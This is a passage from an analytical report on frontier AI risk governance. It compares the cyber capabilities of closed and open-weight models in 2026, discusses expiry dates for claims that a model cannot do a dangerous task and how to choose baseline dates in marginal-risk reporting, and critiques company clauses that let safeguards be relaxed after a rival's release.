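### The cyber comparisons of 2026

These measurements mattered to a public argument about Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the model only to selected companies so they could fix their software before criminals had anything similar. AISI calls this interval preparation time. Its value depends on how much the model improved on earlier ones and how soon an open model would match it.

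Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence, estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 in developing exploits (turning a known flaw into a working attack), with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. People who had thought it no better than GPT-5.5 had often looked at results for an early version of Mythos, or at tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

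The evidence was much less clear for finding flaws. Disclosures of serious flaws at 21 organisations were 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic had also put up to $100 million of free usage into the search. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. On curl, one of the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The result of a later comparison, in a post reproduced by the Romanian news agency Mediafax, also depended heavily on the baseline. Thirteen firms with access to Mythos disclosed about 120% more flaws when compared with Chinese technology firms, but only about 40% more when compared with other large non-Chinese firms.

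A seven-month lead on top of the normal lag of four to seven months would have lasted until the spring of 2027 if open models had kept to their usual pace. By the autumn of 2026, some observers thought the lead was already gone. Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws.

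Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early autumn that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos and that little had happened since its release. He concluded that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been open-weight in April. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which people called Black October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but says he is nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" is the right word. He now expects an expensive change in how the industry works with software.

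Lambert's original argument depends on GLM-5.3 being as good as Mythos Preview, and Epoch's cyber index, which puts it 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier, casts some doubt on this. If that lag is counted from the release of the weights, due in late August, GLM-5.3 matched the frontier of late January or February, before Mythos Preview, and a quiet September is little evidence of what an open Mythos would have done. If it is counted from mid-October, GLM-5.3 matched the frontier of mid-March to mid-April and may barely have matched Mythos Preview.

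Black October does not settle the matter either. A disclosure means somebody, often a defender, reported a flaw. A rise in disclosures could come from defenders with closed models, attackers with open ones, or both, so it cannot show what GLM-5.3 added. Lambert also points out that a working exploit is only one step in an attack. This is a fair reason to doubt the most alarming forecasts, but it applies equally to the benchmark scores both sides rely on.

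A November test seems to show that the gap between restricted and public models had nearly closed. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which retells a Wired report, describes two simulated company networks built by the evaluation company Vals. A version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol open only to approved partners completed about 81% of the objectives, and a DeepSeek model that anyone can download completed 73%. These figures are averages over the two networks, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*.

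The average hides a difference between the two networks. On the harder one, where the model had to get through one company to reach another, OpenAI's model completed 27 of 31 objectives (87%) and DeepSeek's completed 21 (68%). If both networks count equally in the average, DeepSeek's model must have scored about 78% on the easier one and OpenAI's about 75%. So DeepSeek was level or slightly ahead on the easier network and 19 points behind on the longer, harder one, much as in AISI's results. Two networks are too few to measure the lag precisely. OpenAI also announced another restricted model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November.

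Open models did even better in a security company's test. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that A Security, an Israeli firm, planted 14 flaws in each of several purpose-built web applications and tried two open models and five closed ones. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, while GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash both found 86%. With 14 flaws, that gap is one flaw. The test also left out the restricted closed models built for security work, and every model worked inside A Security's own system of four agents, which gave it 100 leads to follow. The test is therefore good evidence that an open model in a well-made scaffold can do this job, but weak evidence of how far open models are from the frontier.

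Price may matter more than these small differences in score. Vals paid $2 to $3 for each attempt with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol, so one attempt with the closed model cost as much as 6 to 23 attempts with the open one. The difference was even wider in AISI's tests, where a full run on its main network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at list prices, a ratio of roughly 70 to 1. Both AISI and Vals compared the models attempt by attempt. If a claim sets a budget in dollars, the cheaper model has to be allowed as many attempts as the budget covers, and the lag could then be shorter. But extra attempts help only where failure is partly a matter of luck, so they won't help a model that always stalls at the same step.

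The evidence suggests that by late 2026 open models were close to the closed frontier on short, well-defined cyber tasks but some way behind on long ones. The short tasks may be enough for many attackers. A claim made in spring 2026 that public tools could not do a given cyber task would have needed checking again by autumn, whether or not Lambert's argument is right.

### Expiry dates, safety margins and re-testing

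Since F keeps growing, an inability claim should have an expiry date, after which nobody should rely on it without a new test. A simple way to set that date is to start from the test date, add the shortest plausible time in which public models could close the remaining gap, and subtract the time needed to re-test and respond.

Suppose a developer shows in early June that M cannot do T with any public model, but could with today's best closed model. By Epoch's lenient rule, an equally good open model might appear four months later, in early October. If re-testing takes six weeks, it should begin by late August to finish by then. This is a sensible way to schedule the re-test, but it is not a forecast that the claim will fail in October.

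AISI's figures on the length of cyber tasks allow a similar calculation and show how easily such dates can change. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of task models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and it later reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both trends. Suppose the dangerous task is four times as long as the longest task public models can complete, and that public models improve at the same rate. Two doublings would take 16 months by the first estimate and about 9 by the second. A developer who had used the November figure would have had to move the expiry date more than six months earlier after a single revision.

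A claim may also need to hold after foreseeable future releases. Z.ai gave two weeks' notice of the GLM-5.3 weights, and when AISI published its comparison in July, Moonshot had already announced that it would release the Kimi K3 weights at the end of that month. Two weeks is hardly enough time to repeat a serious evaluation, so the original test has to include a safety margin.

A tester can use a current closed model to stand in for the open models of the near future. If open models trail by four to seven months, today's best closed model, tested without its safeguards, is a fair approximation of what people may be able to download four to seven months from now. The tester can add it to F and see whether M still fails. If it does, the developer has some reason to set a later expiry date. The approximation is worse for long tasks, where open models are further behind.

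The same precaution would be a mistake in an argument that M adds little. Adding a future model to F makes an inability claim harder to support, so it errs on the safe side. In a marginal-risk comparison, the future model goes into the baseline and makes M's uplift look smaller. A developer could then excuse a dangerous release by pointing to a competitor's model that may arrive late or never. Foreseeable releases should count against a claim of safety and never in its favour. (How to date the baseline in such comparisons is a question in its own right.)

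An expiry date also needs some triggers for re-testing early:

- An open-weight model appears that is clearly better than anything on the list at tasks close to T.
- Somebody publishes a scaffold or a fine-tuned copy that raises M's own score.
- Prices fall far enough for the budget to buy several times as many attempts.
- A developer announces that it will soon publish a stronger model.

A general index is not specific enough for the first of these triggers. GLM-5.2 trailed by about six months on CAISI's tests overall but by about four months on its cyber tests, so a developer who watched only the overall score would have noticed the change in cyber skill too late.

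The framework by Tse and colleagues can accommodate such triggers. It adopts two kinds of threshold from an earlier framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab: red lines, which are unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines, which are early signs that a developer should strengthen its precautions. Tse and colleagues want the test results that trigger a response before release to be set more conservatively for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a developer can still restrict or withdraw a closed model after a bad re-test. They also analyze risk after release, and they consider society's resilience and the setting in which a model is used as well as its capabilities, so an assessment can change even if the model's weights stay the same.

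A wide margin can also block useful releases. A developer who assumes the worst about every future release would hold back models that add almost nothing to the danger. Open weights let defenders inspect a model, adapt it and run it on their own machines, and they let people build tools for languages that large companies neglect. Tse and colleagues accept that the benefits of openness may outweigh the additional risk and do not claim to have settled the trade-off. The margin should at least depend on the harm in question, because a failed claim about nuisance spam is tolerable for a few weeks but one about biological weapons is not. Re-testing an open-weight model after its release still helps defenders and governments prepare, but it can't replace a margin that the developer left out beforehand.

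## Choosing the date of the baseline

A developer who reports how much a model adds to some danger has to choose a baseline. A new chatbot may add a lot compared with the tools people had in 2021 but almost nothing compared with last month's open-weight models. Both findings can be accurate, so readers need to know the baseline's date to understand what the developer measured.

### What each baseline measures

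A fixed baseline contains the tools available on a stated past date. A rolling baseline contains the tools available at the time of the assessment, and a forecast baseline adds those the analyst expects others to publish later. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) sort baselines by content rather than date. Their pre-AI baseline excludes modern AI systems, and their post-AI baseline includes the available models that do most to enable the risk.

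A baseline set at a past date can still include AI. Alaga and Chen give 2023-level technology as an example of a pre-AI baseline, but GPT-4 came out in March 2023. An analyst can also exclude AI without choosing a past date, by asking what people could do today with everything except AI.

An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose a novice with the tools of 2021 had a 10% chance of completing a dangerous task. Since then, cheaper laboratory services have raised the chance to 13% without any AI. The best public models raise it to 31%, and a new model, M, would raise it to 33%. A competitor plans to publish a model next year that would also raise it to 33%, after which M would add nothing.

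| Baseline | Rise with M | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 23 points | How much has the danger grown since 2021? |
| Today's tools without AI | 20 points | How much of today's danger comes from AI? |
| Best public models today | 2 points | What would releasing M change now? |
| Public models expected next year | 0 points | Would the release still matter next year? |

If F_now is what people can use for free today and F_2021 is what they could use then, the rise since 2021 splits into two parts:

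p(M, F_now) − p(F_2021) = [p(M, F_now) − p(F_now)] + [p(F_now) − p(F_2021)] = 2 + 21

This comparison breaks the matching rule because the person with M also has five years of other improvements, so it would be wrong to attribute all 23 points to M. But the other 21 points are real, and an analyst who uses only a rolling baseline never counts them.

Forecast baselines are the easiest to abuse. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if companies allow for the systems they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Suppose two companies each have an unpublished model that would raise the novice's chance from 10% to 38%. Measured against today's tools, either release adds 28 points, and seeing that rise might lead both companies to hold back. But if each assumes the other will publish, each calculates that its own release adds nothing,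 so both publish and both forecasts come true.

### How small steps add up

The choice between a fixed and a rolling baseline matters most over a series of releases. Suppose novices start with a 10% chance of success, a developer must apply safeguards if its model raises that chance by more than 5 points, and each release adds 2 points to the chance novices have with the best public model.

| Release | Chance of success | Rise over the fixed baseline | Rise over the best public model |
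|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 2 points | 2 points |
| 2 | 14% | 4 points | 2 points |
| 3 | 16% | 6 points | 2 points |
| 10 | 30% | 20 points | 2 points |

The third release requires safeguards under the fixed baseline, but no release does under the rolling baseline, even though novices succeed three times as often by the tenth. In general, if each release adds d points and the limit is D, a fixed baseline requires safeguards at the first release n for which n × d > D. A rolling baseline requires them only if d > D, however many releases there have been.

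*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* compares this to boiling a frog. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, calls it "risk creep" in its report on setting thresholds for extreme risks. The report adds that an irresponsible company can move the baseline for everyone by publishing a risky model.

A rolling rule limits the size of each step but not the total increase. A developer with a 6-point improvement ready could therefore avoid the safeguards by publishing it in three 2-point steps. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* lists a company's own previous model among its baselines, and this baseline has the same weakness if a single company makes all the releases. If three companies take turns, however, each new model is 6 points above its maker's last one, so the rule applies from the fourth release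 onwards. The danger to the public is the same in both cases, so the rule should not depend on how many companies make the releases.

A partial fix is to compare each model with the best public model from a year earlier. With three releases a year, the rise is 6 points and the safeguards apply, but with two it is only 4 points and they don't, so this comparison still misses slow growth.

Stating the limit as a percentage of the existing risk would make matters worse. A rise from 10% to 12% increases the chance of success by a fifth, but a rise from 28% to 30% increases it by only about 7%, so equal steps would look smaller as the existing risk rose. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends absolute figures for a related reason: the same percentage rise means far more deaths when the cause is common, like heart attacks, than when it is rare, like shark attacks.

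The example assumes that every earlier release stays public and unprotected. If the third developer applies safeguards that work, attackers stay at 14%, and the fixed baseline has worked as intended. If other companies ignore the rule, the total keeps rising, and the fixed baseline measures the rise without preventing it.

### The dates that companies use

Companies mix these baselines, sometimes within one document. Under OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version), a model reaches the High level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". For AI research, High means an effect equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable engineering assistant, compared with those researchers' 2024 baseline. A model can reach the next level, Critical, by enabling a generation's worth of progress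 in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. The cybersecurity threshold refers to removing "existing bottlenecks" without giving a date, so which bottlenecks count depends on when someone reads it.

OpenAI also tracks a category of risk only if the harm is "net new", meaning that people could not cause it without frontier AI, using only existing tools such as those of 2021. It says it took its criteria partly from Meta. But according to the Frontier Model Forum, Meta asks whether a model enables outcomes that nobody could achieve with existing resources "including other frontier models". Both companies use the phrase "net new", but only Meta's baseline includes frontier models. An attack that a rival's frontier model already makes possible can therefore still be net new for OpenAI but not for Meta.

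According to the Frontier Model Forum, Microsoft considers what a model adds to currently available tools, explicitly including open-weight models, and Amazon considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools. Microsoft's baseline is clearly rolling. Amazon's probably is too, although "existing tools" may or may not include AI.

The Frontier Model Forum also reports a fixed 2023 baseline at Anthropic. This fits the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that took effect in May 2025. Under that version, Anthropic assessed help with weapons by comparing what attackers could do with full access to the model to what they could do with "2023-level online resources". It assumed that they had money and up to a year, but no specialist training at the start.

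Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) no longer attaches a date to the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, which covers significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds. The date 2023 now appears only in a footnote to the threshold for novel weapons. A model meets that threshold if a well-funded team could use it for work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists. In that footnote, "otherwise" means, for example, in a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

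| Policy and threshold | Baseline |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025, biology | Tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, April 2025, AI research | 2024 |
| OpenAI, April 2025, cybersecurity | No date |
| Anthropic, May 2025, weapons made with novices' skills | Online resources of 2023 |
| Anthropic, July 2026, known weapons | No date |
| Anthropic, July 2026, novel weapons | Best AI models of 2023 |
| Anthropic, July 2026, AI research | Progress without significant help from AI |

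The threshold for known weapons no longer gives a baseline date, which could matter. If "significantly help" meant help beyond what today's public models provide, a model might stop meeting the threshold only because competitors had released something similar. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its current protections against this threat, so the change may have little effect in practice. Still, outsiders can no longer tell from the threshold alone which baseline Anthropic is using.

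Anthropic's baseline for AI research has changed more. In 2025 the company estimated that effective compute, which combines training compute with improvements in method, had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. Its threshold was two years of such growth in one, or roughly 1,000-fold. Version 3.0, in February 2026, still referred to progress between 2018 and 2024, according to the change log in Anthropic (2026). Version 3.4 drops the dates. The test is now whether progress has doubled compared with both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate Anthropic observed when AI contributed little to the research.

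The July revision also settled how to treat help from AI that only offsets a slowdown elsewhere. Suppose AI progress multiplies effective computing by 9 each year, as it did before, but would have slowed to a factor of 3 without AI tools. The pace is double what it would have been without the tools, because a factor of 9 is two years' growth at a factor of 3, but it is no faster than in the past. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, since it wants to detect an acceleration. A reader who wanted to know how much AI contributes to AI research would need to compare the pace with what it would have been without the tools.

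OpenAI's baseline dates may soon change too. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely date from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new safety reviews and layers of protection at each stage of development. These changes concern how OpenAI contains its models, not what it compares them with.

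OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, keeps the 2021 baseline for the middle of its three levels of biological and chemical risk. But its lowest level, which covers models with minimal advantage over "publicly available information or search engines", gives no date. A model with little advantage over a 2026 search engine but a large advantage over the tools of 2021 seems to fit both levels. OpenAI could remove the overlap by using the same date in both descriptions.

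### The case against a fixed date

The Frontier Model Forum objects that threats change over time, sometimes for reasons unrelated to AI. In the invented example, 3 of the 23 points since 2021 came from cheaper laboratory services. A developer that used the 2021 baseline without adjustment would be held responsible for those 3 points. Using today's tools without AI as the baseline avoids this problem, but it requires estimating what people could do without AI at a time when AI is widely used.

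Changes since the baseline date can also make attacks harder. If suppliers now check their customers more carefully, a novice with a good model may do worse today than a novice with a search engine did in 2021. Measuring the rise from a fixed date accounts for such defences if the person with the model faces them in the test. Given this objection, it makes sense to separate the causes of the rise while continuing to measure it.

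A more serious problem is that a fixed baseline burdens careful developers. In the series of releases described earlier, suppose the best public model has already brought novices to 30%, and a small company wants to publish a model that would bring them only to 17%. This is 7 points above the fixed baseline, so the company has to apply safeguards, even though attackers can download a much better model. The company pays for the safeguards and its customers put up with them, but the safeguards hardly reduce the danger.

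Anthropic makes a broader version of this argument for the 2026 rewrite of its policy. In the earlier version, it promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now argues that if one developer paused to add protections while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose the ability to do safety research. The Frontier Model Forum also thinks that companies may be unable to sustain fixed standards unless the whole industry or an international body adopts them.

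Both have a commercial interest in flexible rules, since fixed standards would slow the developers that follow them. The argument also concerns what a developer should promise to do, and it is possible to accept it and still want the developer to measure the rise since 2021. If anything, the measurement becomes more important when no single company can stop the rise, because governments and people who build defences need to know how large it has become. (Clauses that let a company relax its safeguards after a rival's release raise separate problems.)

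The best argument for a 2021 baseline is that it came before the public had capable chatbots, and that society had some experience of living with the risks of that time. This doesn't show that those risks were acceptable. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic said it chose 2023 for a more modest purpose, to understand how much risk the current generation of models was creating. For this, using the same date consistently matters more than the choice of date.

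### Why a trial cannot easily go back to 2021

An experiment to measure a rise since 2021 would give one group a model and the other group the tools of 2021. The second group is hard to arrange because AI is now built into search engines and ordinary software. A search engine may answer a question with AI-written text before it lists any websites, and some of those websites also contain AI text. A control group that uses today's internet therefore gets some help from AI, even if nobody in it opens a chatbot.

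AI text on the internet makes the control group more successful, so the trial understates how much a model adds to the tools of 2021. Suppose the true chance of success was 10% in 2021, a model raises it to 33%, and AI text on the internet raises the control group's chance to 18%. The trial would measure a rise of 15 percentage points, when the rise since 2021 is 23. Other changes have the opposite effect. Useful pages from 2021 have disappeared, and people used to chatbots may be worse at searching without them. Anthropic conceded in 2025 that its comparison with 2023 was "hard to make in practice" and served to explain what the threshold meant.

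The measured benefit of a language model depends on what the control group can use. In a trial that Hong and colleagues reported in February 2026, 153 novices attempted laboratory work in biology. The success rate was 5.2% with language models and 6.6% in the control group, which had the internet. These percentages fit 4 successes among 77 people with language models and 5 among 76 people in the control group.

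The result gives no sign that the models helped people finish the work, but it does not show whether they would help compared with the tools of 2021, which is the comparison in OpenAI's threshold. To judge how close a control group comes to that baseline, readers need to know whether the testers turned off AI answers in the search engine, whether they blocked chatbots, and how they checked. Even under a strict ban, participants can still find AI-generated text on ordinary websites. This could hide part of a real benefit, though the low success rate in both groups suggests that something other than a lack of information stopped most people.

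The trial was also too small to rule out the 5-point rise in the earlier example. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of the models runs from about 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better. A trial would need about 515 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 11.6%.

Small steps are even harder to detect. A trial of the first release in the example, which takes novices from 10% to 12%, would need about 3,800 people per group. With a rolling baseline, every later release needs a trial at least as large. A trial of the third release against the fixed baseline, which compares 16% with 10%, would need only about 490 per group. Developers who run small trials against the latest public model could therefore find no significant effect in any of them, even as the total effect becomes large enough for a modest trial to detect.

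### Archives, cut-off dates and two baselines

One remedy is to save a copy of the tools and use it for later control groups. Open-weight models are easy to save, because the same weights and software will work in much the same way years later. A closed model can be used only while its developer keeps it available. This is a problem for a baseline containing "the best AI models as of 2023", since many of the best were closed.

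The internet is harder to save. Web archives have many pages from 2021, but a tester also needs a search engine for them, and a poor one would handicap the control group. An archive also can't supply the people who would have answered a novice's questions on a forum, or erase what participants have since learned from AI, so it only roughly recreates the conditions of 2021. Archiving works better for future studies, because a tester who saves a set of websites, programs and open-weight models today can give exactly the same set to control groups in 2028 and 2030.

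Where a trial is impossible, an analyst can estimate the earlier risk from records. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* builds its baseline, the risk without language models, from the historical frequency of events, incident reports and case studies, which experts then review. This avoids contamination, because AI text on today's websites doesn't change how many attacks took place in 2021. The method should work best for common crimes such as phishing. Biological attacks are very rare, so estimates for them will depend heavily on the experts' judgement.

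Stating a cut-off date takes much less work than either of these and improves any comparison. The date should be a specific day, because a baseline of "2023" could end before or after the release of GPT-4. The developer should also list what was available on that day and what the baseline left out, since readers can't tell from a date alone whether the control group had open-weight models. Stating the date lets readers see when two developers have measured from different starting points, though it doesn't recreate the conditions of that day. Alaga and Chen found that developers' policies were inconsistent in specifying the baseline, and recommend that developers at least make clear whether it is pre-AI or post-AI.

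The most useful remedy is to report against two baselines, one fixed and one rolling. For the invented model M, the developer would report a gain of 23 points since 2021 and 2 points beyond the best public models. The 21-point difference is what the public had already gained. Reporting only the 23 points would make M look like the cause of the whole rise, while reporting only the 2 points would make the situation look safe.

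OpenAI roughly followed this pattern with gpt-oss. It asked whether the model reached High in biology, which it defines against the tools of 2021, and how the model compared with competing open models. But it had no control group using 2021 tools, so it relied on judgement and indirect evidence to answer the first question.

Anthropic has similarly promised in its published risk reports to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. This is a good commitment, and it would be easier to check if the reports also gave a dated baseline for each threat.

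Measuring both figures by experiment takes three groups: one with the fixed baseline, one with the best public models, and one with those models and M. With about 500 people per group, the trial would need 1,500 participants and still be too small to detect a 2-point effect from M. A cheaper plan is to run one large trial a year comparing public models as a whole with the fixed baseline, and use benchmark scores to judge what each new release adds. Several developers could share the cost, since the yearly result would be the same for all of them.

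Forecasts should appear separately from both figures. OpenAI commits in its Frontier Governance Framework to recording the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk might no longer hold. The expected release of a rival model would be one such condition.

Developers also need to decide in advance what they will do when the two figures diverge. If the rise since 2021 is large and the latest model adds little, withholding that model will not bring the total down. Stronger defences or joint action by several developers and governments might, but these take time to arrange. Alaga and Chen therefore recommend that developers prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. In the example with 2-point steps, a limit of 5 points allows two releases, so the preparation has to start before the third.

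## Rules that depend on what is already public

Several AI companies have written policies on what they may do when a rival's release raises the total risk and their own model adds little to it. Some of these policies allow the company to relax its safeguards. A few laws similarly exempt a model, or some of the harm it could do, when people can get the same thing elsewhere. Each of these rules implicitly relies on a list of free resources, F, so a developer's duties can change whenever someone adds to the list.

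### OpenAI's marginal-risk clause

OpenAI's clause is in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. It applies when another frontier developer builds or releases a system that reaches the High or Critical danger level without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area of capability, on four conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed that this has happened.
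- It judges that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

The last condition limits how far standards can fall. If two companies both had this condition, they could not keep undercutting each other, because each would have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other's. But OpenAI does not say how much more protective it will be. If its safeguards stopped 95% of attempts at misuse and a rival's stopped 50%, OpenAI could drop to 51% and still meet the condition. Only its own judgement of what counts as a meaningful increase in risk would prevent that drop.

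When the clause appeared, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause allows this, but a rival's release is not enough by itself. The Critical case is the least clear, because the framework otherwise requires OpenAI to halt development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI does not explain whether a rival's lack of safeguards could allow development to resume, and it does not promise to restore its own safeguards if the rival later improves.

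Rivals' releases can also affect OpenAI's decisions without the clause. When OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models, using public evidence about how well those companies protect them. This step requires neither rigorous confirmation nor a public announcement. The group could therefore accept weaker safeguards because of a rival's release, and outsiders might never learn that the release was the reason.

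The marginal-risk clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no counterpart in its Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to meet Californian and European law. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, though its assessment may draw on market analyses and lessons from other deployed models. California requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish under its law, so OpenAI probably couldn't excuse a breach of this framework by pointing to the marginal-risk clause. OpenAI (2026) still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, but it has been rewriting that framework since August 2026, so the clause may change.

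### Anthropic's commitments about competitors

Anthropic had a similar clause until February 2026. It said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. If it did so, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation. The original 2023 policy had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards only in an extreme emergency.

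The current policy works in the opposite direction. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that under its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection and could go lower if competitors did less. It now starts from a lower level and goes higher if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead. An appendix to version 3.4 sets out three situations.

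| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay as needed while it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, delaying if necessary |
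| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

"Highly capable" means the model has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, so the first two promises do not apply to a model that is dangerous only because it helps people make weapons. Anthropic has separately promised to keep its existing protections against that danger whatever its competitors do.

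The second promise does not apply if even one competitor is careless. It also does not apply if a careful competitor keeps its safety work secret, because Anthropic would then lack the evidence. Anthropic admits that it will often not know enough to tell whether one of these situations has arisen. The two companies' rules have opposite defaults when the company cannot confirm what a rival has done. OpenAI's safeguards stay unchanged, whereas Anthropic's stronger commitment does not take effect, though Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

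Anthropic has also made the argument from marginal risk harder to use. If it finds that the industry as a whole is creating a high absolute risk, and it partly justifies going ahead by comparison with other developers, its published risk report must describe:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors
- how the comparison affected its assessment
- what benefits it expects from continuing
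- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

Normally, approval of the report by the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy is enough. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees, must approve the report. This is a useful check, although Anthropic decides whether the role was major.

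Williams and Freund were at first unhappy with the 2026 rewrite but came to prefer it to the old clause, which would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. They still worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their promises without adding anything in return.

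### Google DeepMind's security levels

Google DeepMind's adjustment covers only security, meaning the protection of a model's weights from theft. Version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) recommends a level of security for each dangerous capability. The company may change that level if a model's capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of other publicly available models with weaker security. It reasons that stronger security would bring little benefit in that case.

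This is persuasive if the other model has open weights, because a thief would gain little beyond what anyone can already download. It is less persuasive if "publicly available" includes closed models, and the clause does not distinguish between the two. Customers of a closed model still face the developer's filters, but a thief with the weights can remove the safeguards and keep the model permanently.

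Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework in April 2026. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), the company's announcement, was updated for the new version. It mentions new capability levels for less extreme risks but no change to this clause. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes a stricter security standard called Level 2+ but criticises the company for still relying on internal judgement with little external accountability.

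### What a company would have to establish

In October 2025, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London non-profit, published the most detailed critique of these clauses, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. They argue that a company must establish three things before it can safely lower its safeguards.

The first is that the rival's model has crossed the danger threshold. This is hard to establish even for a company's own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections while it was still working out whether the model needed them. For a rival's model, a company may have to rely on press releases and on tests that are not comparable with its own. If it overestimates the rival, it may lower its safeguards for no good reason.

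The company must then show that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Companies keep some safeguards secret, and outsiders cannot discover all of them by prompting the model. Different safeguard techniques may also work equally well. The GovAI researchers add that companies seem to have no rigorous way to measure the effectiveness of even their own safeguards, and that bias may lead them to overrate their own and underrate a competitor's.

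Finally, the company has to show that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk. It therefore has to define a meaningful increase and work out which safeguards it can reduce, and by how much, without causing one.

Small doubts at each stage add up. If a company is 90% sure at each of the three stages, and its errors are independent, the chance that it is right at all three is only 73%. OpenAI's requirement to "rigorously confirm" a rival's behaviour is a sensible response, but none of the companies explains how it would carry out these steps.

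The first two are much easier if the rival has published its weights, because the company can then download the model and test it directly. It also does not have to guess at hidden safeguards, because fine-tuning can usually remove the built-in ones at little cost. The third is no easier, because it depends on what people will do.

### Why the total can rise

The companies' argument works best for misuse, but even there it assumes that dangerous users would switch to the unprotected model. The GovAI researchers point out that some may not know about that model or realise what it can do. Others may find it hard to run, particularly if they have to move from a website to an open-weight model. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model, and 20% of those who use the unprotected rival succeed. If all of them switched, 200 would succeed, but fewer would if some did not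 switch.

| | All 1,000 switch to the rival | 600 switch and 400 stay |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps its safeguards (2% of its misusers succeed) | 200 successes | 120 + 8 = 128 |
| Company lowers its safeguards (18% succeed) | 200 successes | 120 + 72 = 192 |

If everybody switches, the company's safeguards make no difference. If 400 people stay with the model they know, lowering the safeguards increases the number of successes by half, even though they are still slightly stronger than the rival's. The argument also fails if the two models are more useful together than separately, as in the earlier research on combinations of safe models.

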